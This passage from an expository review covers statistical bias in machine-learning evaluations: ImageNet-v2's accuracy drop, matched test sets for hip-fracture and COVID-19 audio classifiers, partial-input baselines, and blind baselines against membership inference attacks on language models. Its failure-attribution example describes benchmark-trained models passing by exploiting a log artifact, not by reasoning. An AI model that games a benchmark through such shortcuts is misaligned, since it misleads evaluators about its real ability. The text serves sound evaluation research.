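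The correction also weakens the evidence that more accurate classifiers are more robust. Recht and colleagues had taken the slope of 1.11 as a sign of this. Engstrom and colleagues, using their own set of classifiers, found a slope of 1.13 before the correction and 1.01 ± 0.09 after it. Gains on ImageNet still carry over in full to new images, but there is no longer clear evidence that the gains on new images are larger.

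### Statistical bias or confounding

Engstrom and colleagues call the error statistical bias, but an epidemiologist could reasonably call it residual confounding. The researchers are comparing how often a classifier is right on two groups of images. Difficulty differs between the groups and affects whether the classifier is right, so it confounds the comparison. The researchers adjusted for difficulty using a noisy measurement, so some of its influence remained. The same thing can happen with any inaccurately measured confounder. Engstrom and colleagues themselves note that the matching step is an instance of what causal inference calls covariate balancing.

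Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different remedies if "confounding" means a bias that remains even with perfect measurement. Perfect measurement would remove this bias. In the model, the weight on the unfiltered pool is (a+b)/(n+a+b), which approaches zero as n, the number of workers per image, grows. In the real data, the gap fell steadily as Engstrom and colleagues used more workers. The bias is therefore statistical by the definitions used here.

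More images would not have reduced the bias, because its formula doesn't contain the number of images. When Engstrom and colleagues used half as many, their simplest estimate hardly changed. Asking whether a bias shrinks with "more data" is therefore too vague a test, since the answer here depends on whether the extra data are images or workers' judgements.

The original drop of 11.7 points greatly overstates how fragile classifiers are when they are tested on new photographs that are as easy to recognise as the old ones. But the drop is real for a shift towards photographs that fewer people accept, and Recht and colleagues' three test sets show that classifiers are very sensitive to this kind of shift.

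### Are the images harder for people?

The four creators of ImageNet-v2 continued to treat it as a test of robustness. All four worked on *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at the same conference as Engstrom and colleagues' paper and doesn't discuss it. The study contains the best argument for taking the drop seriously. Five of its authors trained themselves to recognise all 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,000 images from each test set. An answer counted as correct if it named anything in the picture that had a valid label. By this standard, classifiers scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original test set, but each person's accuracy differed by at most one point between the two sets.

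If people can recognise the new images just as well, then a classifier could too, however the images were selected. This is an argument that the difference between the two sets should not matter to a good classifier, and it is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' explanation of why the sets differ.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. With 1,000 images from each set and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error of each person's difference in accuracy between the sets is about one point, so a true human drop of one or two points is possible. Three of the five labellers had reviewed the test images before, though at least six months earlier, and the other two did about as well. The labellers had a detailed guide, example photographs and as much time as they wanted. Ordinary workers glancing at a grid accepted the new images at a rate 4.5 points lower. The new images may therefore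 be harder only for people who look at them quickly.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites the human result as a reason to expect that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap. Three of ImageNet-v2's creators also worked on this study. It compares 204 classifiers by effective robustness, which is how far a classifier's accuracy on the new test set exceeds the accuracy predicted from its old score by the trend across classifiers. A bias that lowers the new scores but keeps them on a common trend line has little effect on this measure, so ImageNet-v2 can still be useful for comparing classifiers even if the size of the average drop is misleading. Almost none of the methods designed to improve robustness helped. The best result came from a network trained with 300 million additional images, whose accuracy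 dropped by 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 predicted by the trend.

### The remaining points

Engstrom and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the 3.6 points they could not explain. One is that their model treats workers as interchangeable. Some workers accept more images than others, whatever the images show. This adds noise that the model leaves out, so the true correction is probably larger.

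Another possible explanation is that workers in the late 2000s may have judged images by slightly different criteria from workers a decade later. The original images passed the first screening and did well enough in the second, but the new images only had to pass the second. This would favour the original images, and recruiting more workers today would not remove the advantage, because they would all apply today's criteria. Adaptation to the old test set and a real distribution shift could also contribute. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these two, because that would require new images from exactly the same distribution as the original test set.

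A later explanation for the drop is that ImageNet-v2 may contain more photographs with several objects than the original test set. The usual score counts only one label per image as correct, so a classifier that answers "screen" for a picture labelled "desk" gets no credit even if both are visible. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that classifiers score significantly lower on such images, and that for nearly a third of them the official label is not what people consider the main object. A larger share of these images would therefore lower scores on ImageNet-v2 for a reason that has little to do with recognition.

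Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, report that about 48% of ImageNet-v2 images have several valid labels, compared with about 16% in ImageNet. They tested 315 classifiers, whose accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2 when only one label per image counted as correct. When any valid label counted, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and 78 classifiers lost less than one point. They conclude that the drop comes largely from the scoring method, although some difference between the datasets remained on images with the same number of labels.

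However, the two percentages come from different labelling projects, and the one that relabelled ImageNet-v2 may have accepted labels more readily. Shankar and colleagues used one procedure for both test sets and, according to Anzaku and colleagues, found several valid labels for 30.0% of the ImageNet images and 34.4% of the ImageNet-v2 images in samples of 1,000. The difference is about 4 points, compared with 32 between the separate projects. A classifier is more likely to be marked correct when more labels are accepted, so more lenient labelling of ImageNet-v2 would artificially shrink the accuracy gap. This would again be statistical bias from measurement, but this time it would make classifiers look more robust than they are.

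The corrections for selection frequency and for multiple labels cannot simply be added together. Workers may accept crowded photographs less often, in which case both corrections would partly count the same images. To find how much of the drop is left, one could label both test sets by the same procedure, then compare images with the same true selection frequency and the same number of valid labels.

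## Hip fracture detection on matched test sets

Matching on noisy readings gave ImageNet-v2 harder images than its creators intended. But matching can also show whether a classifier depends on a shortcut. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used matching to examine a program that detects hip fractures in X-rays.

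Badgeley and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. About 3% showed a fracture. An existing network, trained on ImageNet photographs, converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. They condensed these into ten and fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the ten numbers into a probability of fracture. On 5,970 test images, 207 of them with fractures, this image model had an AUC of 0.78.

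### What the images reveal about the hospital

Badgeley and colleagues then used the same images to predict 19 other variables. Five describe the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall. The other 14 describe the hospital's processes, such as the department, the date, the scanner and whether the doctor marked the order as a priority. Their classifiers predicted all 19 better than chance. They distinguished the two most common scanner models perfectly (AUC 1.00) and predicted priority about as well as fracture (0.79).

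Many of these variables also predict fractures. Without any image, the hospital process variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 and the patient variables with an AUC of 0.79. Adding the image to the hospital process variables did not improve the prediction.

Badgeley and colleagues call all of these variables confounders. Strictly speaking, the scanner is only a nuisance variable. A bad fall is a confounder because it can both break a hip and send the patient to an emergency department with its own scanners.

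The image model could therefore have reached 0.78 by recognising the scanners and patients associated with fractures, without detecting any broken bones. To find out whether it used this shortcut, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set.

### Matching step by step

They built four smaller test sets by case-control subsampling. Each set keeps all 207 images with fractures (the cases) and adds about as many without (the controls). For the first set, they chose the controls at random. For the other three, they matched each case with the most similar control still available. They measured similarity with Gower's distance, which averages the differences between two patients over all the chosen variables. A numerical variable such as age contributes the difference divided by the variable's range, and a categorical variable such as the scanner contributes 0 if the two patients match and 1 if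 they don't.

The fullest version of the procedure matches an 80-year-old woman who had a fracture, a fall and a priority X-ray on scanner A to the most similar patient without a fracture. If the matching works, neither the scanner nor the priority helps predict which of the two has the fracture. A model that relies only on such clues should then do no better than guessing, like the scanner reader on the balanced test set described earlier.

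The preprint of the study, which Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) released under the same title, also counts how many images the model flagged as fractures:

| Test set | AUC (95% interval) | Fractures flagged | Non-fractures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 74% | 26% |
| Random controls | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 78% | 34% |
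| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 74% | 63% |

Matching raises the share of fractures from 3% to 50%, shrinks the test set from 5,970 images to about 400, and breaks the associations between fracture and the matched variables. Choosing controls at random makes only the first two changes. The AUC barely moved on the test set with random controls, so neither the new share of fractures nor the smaller size can explain the drop on the matched set.

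Unlike the AUC, measures that depend on how common fractures are would have been misleading here. For example, the share of flagged images with a real fracture rose from 9% in the full set to 76% in the random set only because fractures were more common in the random set.

The last two columns show that the drop came from more false alarms. The fractures are the same in every row, and the model flagged about three quarters of them each time. Badgeley and colleagues chose the threshold for a positive result separately for each test set, but all five were close to 0.03. The more closely the controls resembled fracture patients in age, symptoms and treatment by the hospital, the more often the model flagged them.

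### Chance and wrong labels

Imprecision from a small test set does not explain the low result on the fully matched set. The random set was about the same size and gave a clear result of 0.77, while the upper end of the interval for the fully matched set is 0.58. That interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the 411 images come from only 186 patients and images of the same patient tend to resemble each other. If each patient effectively counted only once, the interval would be about 1.5 times as wide and its upper end would be near 0.61.

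By contrast, *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy*, a 2026 audit of programs that diagnose neurological diseases from the way people walk, had only 28 people left after strict age matching. One model's score fell to 0.585, with an interval from 0.443 to 0.715, which is consistent with either no diagnostic ability or a useful level of it.

Statistical bias from wrong labels could also explain the difference in AUC between the random and matched sets. A program inferred the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' notes and counted an image as negative if the note mentioned no fracture. Matching might concentrate the labeling errors, because the controls who most resemble fracture patients are the most likely to have a fracture that the note left out. Errors spread evenly over the images would lower the AUC in both sets, so they couldn't explain the difference.

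If a share q of the matched controls really had fractures and the model scored them like the other fractures, the AUC would fall from 0.77 to 0.77(1 − q) + 0.5q. An AUC of 0.52 would require about 93% of the controls to have fractures. That share is implausibly high, so most of the drop must have another cause, and the model's dependence on the matched variables is the obvious candidate.

### A model that passed

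Badgeley and colleagues repeated the procedure on a stronger fracture detector. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) had reported an AUC of 0.994 for this detector on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. In the repeated procedure, it had an AUC of 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls.

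The two models differ in many ways, and no experiment changed these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. Gale and colleagues had more than twice as many training images, about 12% of which showed a fracture. A radiologist reviewed the doubtful labels, which raised label accuracy from about 95% to over 99.9%. A separate network located the hip and cropped the image around it, so the classifier received this region at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the whole X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, which can erase a fine fracture line. Their images also kept the edges of the X-ray, where scanners and hospitals often leave marks. They wanted to compare many models quickly, not to build the best one, so their result is weak evidence of how well a carefully built detector would do.

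The Adelaide test was also easier to pass because it had fewer variables to match on, and these were less strongly associated with fracture. According to Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, the hospital's dataset didn't record the scanner models. The model could therefore still have used differences between scanners as a shortcut for detecting fractures, even on the matched test set.

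But it is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.99. At Mount Sinai, all the hospital process variables together reached only 0.89, and the Adelaide test images all came from one hospital's emergency department, where these variables probably differ less. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested the model on 81 images from Stanford, where a shortcut specific to Adelaide's scanners should not have worked. The model's AUC there was 0.980.

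The same follow-up found problems that a matched AUC would not reveal. At the threshold chosen in Adelaide, the model detected 95.5% of fractures there but only 75.0% at Stanford. Its scores were lower at Stanford, but their order stayed nearly the same, and the AUC depends only on the order. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to detect over 95% of the Stanford fractures. They also found an error rate of 50% among Adelaide patients with abnormal bones, compared with 2.5% overall, though there were only six of these patients.

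### When matching removes too much

A low score on a matched test does not always mean that a classifier uses a shortcut. A fracture can itself lead a doctor to mark an X-ray as a priority, for example because the patient can't stand and one leg looks shorter. Priority patients without a fracture may have dislocations or other injuries that look similar on an X-ray. Matching on priority selects more of these patients as controls, which makes the test harder even for a model that uses only medical signs.

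Epidemiologists call this overmatching. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* explains that matching can select controls who resemble the cases in the factor under study, which makes that factor's association with the disease look weaker. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* similarly warns that matching on variables that lie between a disease and its outcome makes a valid marker appear less accurate than it is.

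Matching leaves the fractures in place, so a model that recognises a broken bone should still rank a broken hip above an unbroken one from an equally urgent patient. Badgeley and colleagues also used as predictors only variables known when staff took the X-ray. This excludes, for example, the time a radiologist took to read the image, which a visible fracture could shorten. Overmatching is therefore a better explanation for a modest drop than for a fall almost to chance. It could still account for some of the drop, but the four test sets can't show how much, because none of them matches on everything except priority.

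They can't fully separate the effects of the patient variables from those of the hospital variables either. Adding pain and falls to the matching happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners. The drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may therefore be partly due to the scanners, even though this step did not match on them.

Whether a lost clue was a shortcut also depends on how people use the model. Badgeley and colleagues see no harm in a fully automatic system using age or a recent fall to predict fractures. But a radiologist who already knows the patient's age will count the same evidence twice if the model has also inferred age from the image. The researchers simulated this with a formula that treats the image model's prediction and the patient variables as independent evidence. The formula had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

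### Comparing the right pairs

Matching in a case-control study doesn't remove confounding by itself. Pearce (2016), in *analysis of matched case control data*, calls the belief that it does a common misconception. Matching can even introduce bias, which the analysis then has to remove. For classifiers, Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that accuracy estimates from matched data can be biased unless the analysis adjusts for the matching variables.

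Suppose that two scanners each supply half of the cases and half of the controls. A classifier gives every image from scanner A a higher score than any image from scanner B, but among images from the same scanner it ranks a case above a control 80% of the time. Now draw a case and a control at random from the whole test set:

- Half of the time they come from the same scanner, and the ranking is right in 80% of these pairs.
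- A quarter of the time the case comes from A and the control from B, and the ranking is always right.
- A quarter of the time it is the other way round, and the ranking is always wrong.

The AUC is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.65. Although the test set is perfectly matched, this AUC understates how well the classifier detects disease on either scanner. Collecting more images would not fix this, but comparing only images from the same scanner would give an AUC of 0.8. This error is statistical bias by the definitions used here, because a better analysis of the same data removes it.

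One such analysis is the covariate-adjusted ROC curve. A ROC curve plots the share of cases detected against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) describes the adjusted version as an average of separate curves, one for each group of patients with the same values of the matching variables, weighted by how common those values are among the cases. *ROCnReg* (2020), which presents software for such calculations, notes that the curve for all patients pooled together can differ from the adjusted one even when a test is equally accurate for every group.

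Badgeley and colleagues pooled all the cases and controls, so the AUC of 0.52 may understate what their model could detect. That is consistent with another of their results, in which adding the image to the patient and hospital variables raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. The image may have added real evidence of fracture or details missing from the hospital's records. Comparing each case only with its own matched control would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The pooled AUC does show that the model is almost useless with a single threshold for everyone once the usual clues are gone.

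### Symptoms, hidden confounders and the real population

Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, applied matching to classifiers that predict COVID-19 infection from voice recordings. They had recordings from 67,842 people, most of whom had taken a COVID-19 test because they reported symptoms. Their best classifier had an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set but only 0.619 after matching on age, gender and symptoms.

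Coppock and colleagues deliberately matched on symptoms, although this looks like overmatching because symptoms are partly consequences of the disease. They wanted to know what the audio adds to a short questionnaire, since it is easier to ask people about a cough than to have a classifier infer one from a recording. They also calculated the AUC separately within groups of matched people and found it similarly low throughout, so the pooling problem is less of a concern.

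The remaining 0.619 could reflect a sound specific to COVID-19, or unrecorded variables such as background noise. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Coppock and colleagues identified cases that could be classified correctly from a simplified version of the data, probably because of confounding, and removed them. The classifier's average accuracy over infected and uninfected people then fell to 0.51, close to chance. The drop is weak evidence, because removing cases that one classifier gets right tends to lower the score of any similar classifier.

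A confounder that the matching missed can make a model look better than it is, so it is the main worry about Gale and colleagues' 0.99. Overmatching usually has the opposite effect, so it is the main worry about Badgeley and colleagues' 0.52.

Even a perfectly matched test does not predict how well a classifier will work in a hospital, because real patients with and without a disease are not matched. In the fully matched hip set, the average age was 74 instead of 61, and the images came from only 6 of the 11 scanners. At Mount Sinai, the image model would probably keep its AUC of 0.78 as long as the hospitals sent the same kinds of patients to the same scanners.

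Coppock and colleagues therefore built another test set to imitate the general population. In one version, 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio classifier had an AUC of 0.733, between its results on the random and matched tests. A classifier that used only symptoms and demographic data did slightly better, at 0.757, and combining the two classifiers gave 0.787. The matched test better showed what the audio classifier had learned, but these figures are more useful for deciding whether to use it.

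### Matched and balanced tests since 2025

Some recent studies of medical images balance only the labels. For example, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) discards images from the larger class until the two classes are about equal in size. Balancing the labels alone does no more to remove a shortcut than Badgeley and colleagues' random subsampling, which left the shortcut intact. The study also tests its classifiers on images from other institutions, which is a better check if those institutions don't share the shortcut.

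For each of three findings, *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (2026) uses 375 images each of men with the finding, men without it, women with it and women without it. Sex cannot predict the label in such a test, but other variables still can. In an analysis of 112,104 chest X-rays, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found that the direction of the X-ray beam was associated with several diagnoses even after adjustment for age and sex. The odds of one finding, consolidation, were more than three times as high in images taken from front to back. This difference probably reflects both the imaging technique and which patients get such images, so matching on beam direction raises the same difficulty as matching on order priority.

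Brain-imaging studies often match on more variables. *Opaque ontology* (2025) paired 5,861 people with psychiatric or neurological diagnoses with healthy controls of the same sex and similar age. It also matched on head movement, which can blur a scan. It repeated the analysis with every diagnostic group cut to 125 cases and 125 controls to check the effect of sample size. *Integrating Multimodal Neuroimaging and Physical-Health Markers for Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2026) matched repeatedly, each time choosing a control at random from the closest candidates, so its results depended less on any one choice of controls. It also matched the training data, which discourages a model from learning the shortcut.

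*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (2026) provides a simple check on the matching. On its 28 matched pairs, a classifier that used only age had an AUC of 0.504, as expected if age no longer predicts the diagnosis. The voice classifier still had an AUC of 0.760, though with an interval from 0.628 to 0.877.

Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, used matching throughout their study. They wanted to detect tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect that doctors mostly scan for in infancy, so a classifier could succeed by recognising small children. They used one scanner and one image reconstruction method, and paired 42 children who had the defect with 42 of the same sex and similar age who did not. The main model had an AUC of 0.829, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.91. Body size and the reason for the scan remained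 unmatched. They also had no unmatched comparison like Badgeley and colleagues' random set, so they could not say how much the matching had changed the results.

Good matches are hard to find when a disease is rare or when nearly all patients with it are scanned on the same machine. Researchers can edit or generate images instead. For example, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds artificial noise to retinal scans as a misleading clue, so the experimenters know exactly which images contain it.

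## Tests that can be passed without the relevant input

Matching on age, scanner or symptoms works only if someone thought of the variable and recorded it. Another way to look for shortcuts is to withhold the information that a task is about and see whether a predictor can still pass the test. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* on a widely used collection of children's chest X-rays, where the task is to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs.

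The collection has 5,216 training images and an official test set of 624. Vangala and colleagues built a predictor that received only the image files' dimensions, size in bytes, colour mode and compression settings, and no pixels. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of pneumonia cases and the share of healthy cases it classified correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5, and so does labelling every image as pneumonia.

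The predictor's balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training pool. When the researchers trained it on the whole pool and tested it on the official test set, it scored 0.496. The standard error for a test set of that size is at most about two percentage points, so this result is consistent with guessing.

Vangala and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of X-ray in the training pool were stored or processed differently. The released data contain too little information to determine how. If file properties were independent of the diagnosis, this predictor could only guess and would score about 0.5, so about 0.49 of its 0.992 score is confounding bias.

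### The networks that saw the X-rays

Vangala and colleagues also trained nine image networks and tested them on the official test set. A small network trained from scratch had a balanced accuracy of 0.697, and eight networks pretrained on other images scored between 0.768 and 0.828. The pretrained networks detected at least 96% of the pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 56% to 67% of the healthy children.

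Vangala and colleagues did not test these networks on a random split of the whole collection. One of their better networks had an ordinary accuracy of 85.8% on the official test set. Other teams pooled the images, split them again at random, and reported ordinary accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%. The studies also used different networks, training methods and decision thresholds, so the gap of 8 to 13 points can't all be attributed to the split.

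But pooling keeps the shortcut available. The official test images are about a tenth of the collection, so about nine tenths of a randomly drawn test set would come from the training pool. If the file-only predictor scored 0.992 on images from the training pool and 0.496 on the official test images, it would average about 0.94 without any view of the lungs. It would probably score higher, because a random split would also put some of the official test images in its training set.

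Losing this shortcut may explain why the image networks do worse on the official test set, but Vangala and colleagues point out that they have not shown that any network learned it. A network is not given a file's size, but it could learn the shortcut from the pixels, because compression leaves patterns in them and resizing distorts pictures of different shapes differently.

The official test images also differ from the training pool in other ways. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the two sets an image came from, using a pretrained network's image features. Its AUC was 0.697, compared with 0.503 after they shuffled the set labels. The AUC was 0.898 for healthy images alone and 0.664 for pneumonia images alone. The healthy images, which the networks most often got wrong, therefore differ more between the sets than the pneumonia images do. Duplicates probably don't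 explain this, because a search at the study's main similarity threshold found no near-copies of test images in the training pool.

Some of the errors come from the decision threshold. The pretrained networks ranked the official test images well, with AUCs from 0.893 to 0.974. But Vangala and colleagues chose the thresholds on images held out from the training pool, and at those thresholds the nine networks averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.787. The best thresholds for the official test set would have raised the average to 0.870, which is slightly optimistic because finding those thresholds requires the test labels.

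Let P be a network's balanced accuracy in the training pool, T its balanced accuracy on the official test set, and I what it would score in the pool if file properties were independent of the diagnosis. Then

P − T = (P − I) + (I − T)

The first bracket is the confounding bias in the pool score. The second is the effect of every other difference between the sets, assuming the file clue neither helps nor hurts on the official test, as the file-only predictor's score of 0.496 suggests.

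Suppose two networks both drop from 0.96 to 0.81. The first relied on file clues and would have scored 0.85 without them, so the lost shortcut accounts for 11 of the 15 points. The second ignored the clues and would still have scored 0.96 without them, so all 15 points come from other differences. The pool score overstated how well the first network could read X-rays, while the second network is fragile when the source of the images changes. Because the drop is the same in both cases, it does not measure fragility by itself.

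### What partial-input baselines show

The file-only predictor is an extreme example of a partial-input baseline, a predictor that does not receive the information the task is about. Researchers often use such baselines in natural language inference, where a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure, in which researchers choose part of the input, delete the rest from every training and test example, train a new model from scratch and test it.

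On SNLI, a large set of such sentence pairs, their model scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone, while guessing would score about 33%. The hypothesis can reveal the answer because the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use certain words when contradicting a premise.

The 70.1% result shows that a program can pass much of this test without comparing the sentences, but a model given both sentences may still use the premise. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports experiments in which editing the premise showed that models trained on such data still used it.

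Models that take the same test can also differ in how much they rely on a clue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined tests in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to find the step that went wrong. This should require comparing steps, but a simple classifier that read each step separately found the faulty one in all 311 runs of one agent system. GPT-4.1 found it in only 58.8% of them, so it was clearly not making full use of the clue that the classifier relied on.

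In 310 of the 311 runs, the same logs contained another clue, because the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the step where the benchmark's creators had inserted the error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's answers scored 99.7% to 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the logs contained extra reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

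Comparing a model with the baseline case by case can reveal more than comparing their totals. On another set of 163 failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the words of the current step each got 82 right, but they both got the same failure right in only 36 cases. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier missed, so it must have used something other than those words on these 46. This comparison doesn't help when the baseline gets everything right, because there are no missed cases on which to check the model.

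A failed baseline also proves less than it seems to. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, in these combinations:

| Correct answer | Premise word + hypothesis word |
|---|---|
| Implies | A + B, C + D, E + F |
| Contradicts | A + F, C + B, E + D |
| Neither | A + D, C + F, E + B |

Every code word appears once with each answer, so neither sentence's code word helps on its own, but the two together always determine the answer. A premise-only baseline and a hypothesis-only baseline would both fail to detect the code, but a model that reads both sentences could score 100% without understanding either.

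Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real data. When they also gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the cases it had previously got wrong. For example, the word "camera" helped it classify "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction, because children near cameras in the training sentences were usually smiling. A baseline's failure therefore rules out such shortcuts only in the inputs it received.

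Even for those inputs, the baseline may have missed a pattern because it had too few training examples or too simple a method. Its test score also has random error. The AUC of a useless predictor has a standard error of about 0.013 with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative test cases, and about 0.04 with 100 of each. With the smaller test set, a score of 0.55 could easily be luck, and a score of 0.50 would not rule out a real but modest clue.

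### Was this text in the training data?

Companies often don't disclose which texts they used to train a language model. Authors may want to know whether their books were among them, and evaluators want to know whether a model was trained on the test questions. Membership inference attacks are programs that predict whether a text was in the training data. Texts that were in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members.

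A language model assigns a probability to each successive word of a text, and training raises these probabilities for the training texts. The simplest attack therefore classifies a text as part of the training data if the model assigns its words high probabilities. More elaborate attacks account for some texts being easy to predict even when the model was not trained on them.

To test an attack, researchers need texts they know to be members and non-members. One well-known dataset, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. The date is a confounder in the strict sense because it determines whether a page could have been in the training data and also influences the page's wording.

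In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested eight such datasets with predictors that never query the language model. Checking whether the dates in a WikiMIA text were all before 2023 found 52.3% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. A classifier that used all the words found 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

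| Dataset | Clue in the text | Measure | Best attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Years and other words | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Vocabulary and formatting | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wikipedia | Changes in vocabulary | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Changes in vocabulary | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Years in citations | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
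| arXiv, two neighbouring months | Changing topics | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI image captions | Traces of translation | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Formatting of the preface | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these margins, such as 0.799 against 0.796, are too small to show that the baseline is better. Das and colleagues also had to recreate three datasets that weren't public, Gutenberg and the two that compare arXiv papers by month, so the scores in those rows come from slightly different texts. But even if the baseline doesn't beat an attack, as long as it does much better than guessing, a high score for the attack is no longer good evidence that the attack detects training data.

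The Gutenberg books show how hard it is to remove such clues by matching. The dataset's creators used only books published between 1850 and 1910, so that members and non-members would be of similar age. But the non-members were added to the Gutenberg website later, when the links in its standard preface ended in ".html" instead of ".htm". Even without any formatting, Das and colleagues' baseline found 16.6% of the members at a false alarm rate of 1%. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, cut off the first and last tenth of each book and still got an AUC of 0.89 from word counts, partly because the books added later contained fewer outdated spellings and offensive words.

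Das and colleagues rightly conclude from their results that these evaluations provide no evidence about whether a model's training data can be detected. They also argue that the attacks exploit the same differences between the texts as a blind baseline, but less well. The scores alone can't establish this, because an attack that detected some memorised texts could still do worse than a program that reads dates. To find out what the attacks can do, researchers have to test them on texts that don't differ in these ways.

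### What random splits show

If texts are chosen for the training data at random, then date, topic and formatting can predict membership only by chance. This also holds for clues nobody has thought of, which is the main advantage of random splits over matching. The Pile, a large public collection of text, comes with such a split. Meeus and colleagues found that their word-count baseline had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven parts of it. On a lightly filtered version of the split, published attacks on a model trained on the Pile scored between 0.47 and 0.54.

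Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, constructed a random split for models that have none. Developers usually shuffle the training texts, and some publish the order along with copies of the model saved during training. At any of these checkpoints, the texts the model has already seen are members and the texts still to come are non-members, and only the shuffle determines which are which. For Pythia models, the blind baselines had AUCs from 0.490 to 0.505 and the attacks from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013.

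Wang and colleagues trained three classifiers for each kind of blind baseline and reported the one that did best on the test texts. This selection raises the reported scores on average, so it can't explain why they are close to 0.5.

The attacks' poor results do not prove that the models remember nothing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that a text may leave little trace when a model is trained on it only once among billions of others, or that members and non-members may be too similar to tell apart. Web texts often repeat each other. Meeus and colleagues report that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the training data, as do 76.9% of those in its held-out computer code. If the attacks are meant to detect whether a model was trained on a text's content, many of the "non-member"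 labels are partly wrong. This measurement error is a statistical bias that makes attacks look weaker than they are.

The obvious remedy, removing non-members that overlap with the training data, can undo the randomisation. Filtering only the non-members leaves an unusual selection of texts on that side, which is the kind of selection effect described at the start. An attack can then succeed by recognising unusual texts. After strict filtering, Meeus and colleagues' word-count baseline reached AUCs of up to 0.86.

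A better check on whether the attacks work at all is to test them on text that the model can easily memorize. The developers of one model inserted random-looking synthetic passages into its training data, and the same generator can produce more passages to serve as non-members. The best attack that Meeus and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.70 on passages that had appeared 1,000 times, but only 0.54 on those that had appeared ten times, no better than their blind baseline. Wang and colleagues also note that a kind of attack that needs much more computation, because it trains many comparison models, has succeeded on ordinary training data.

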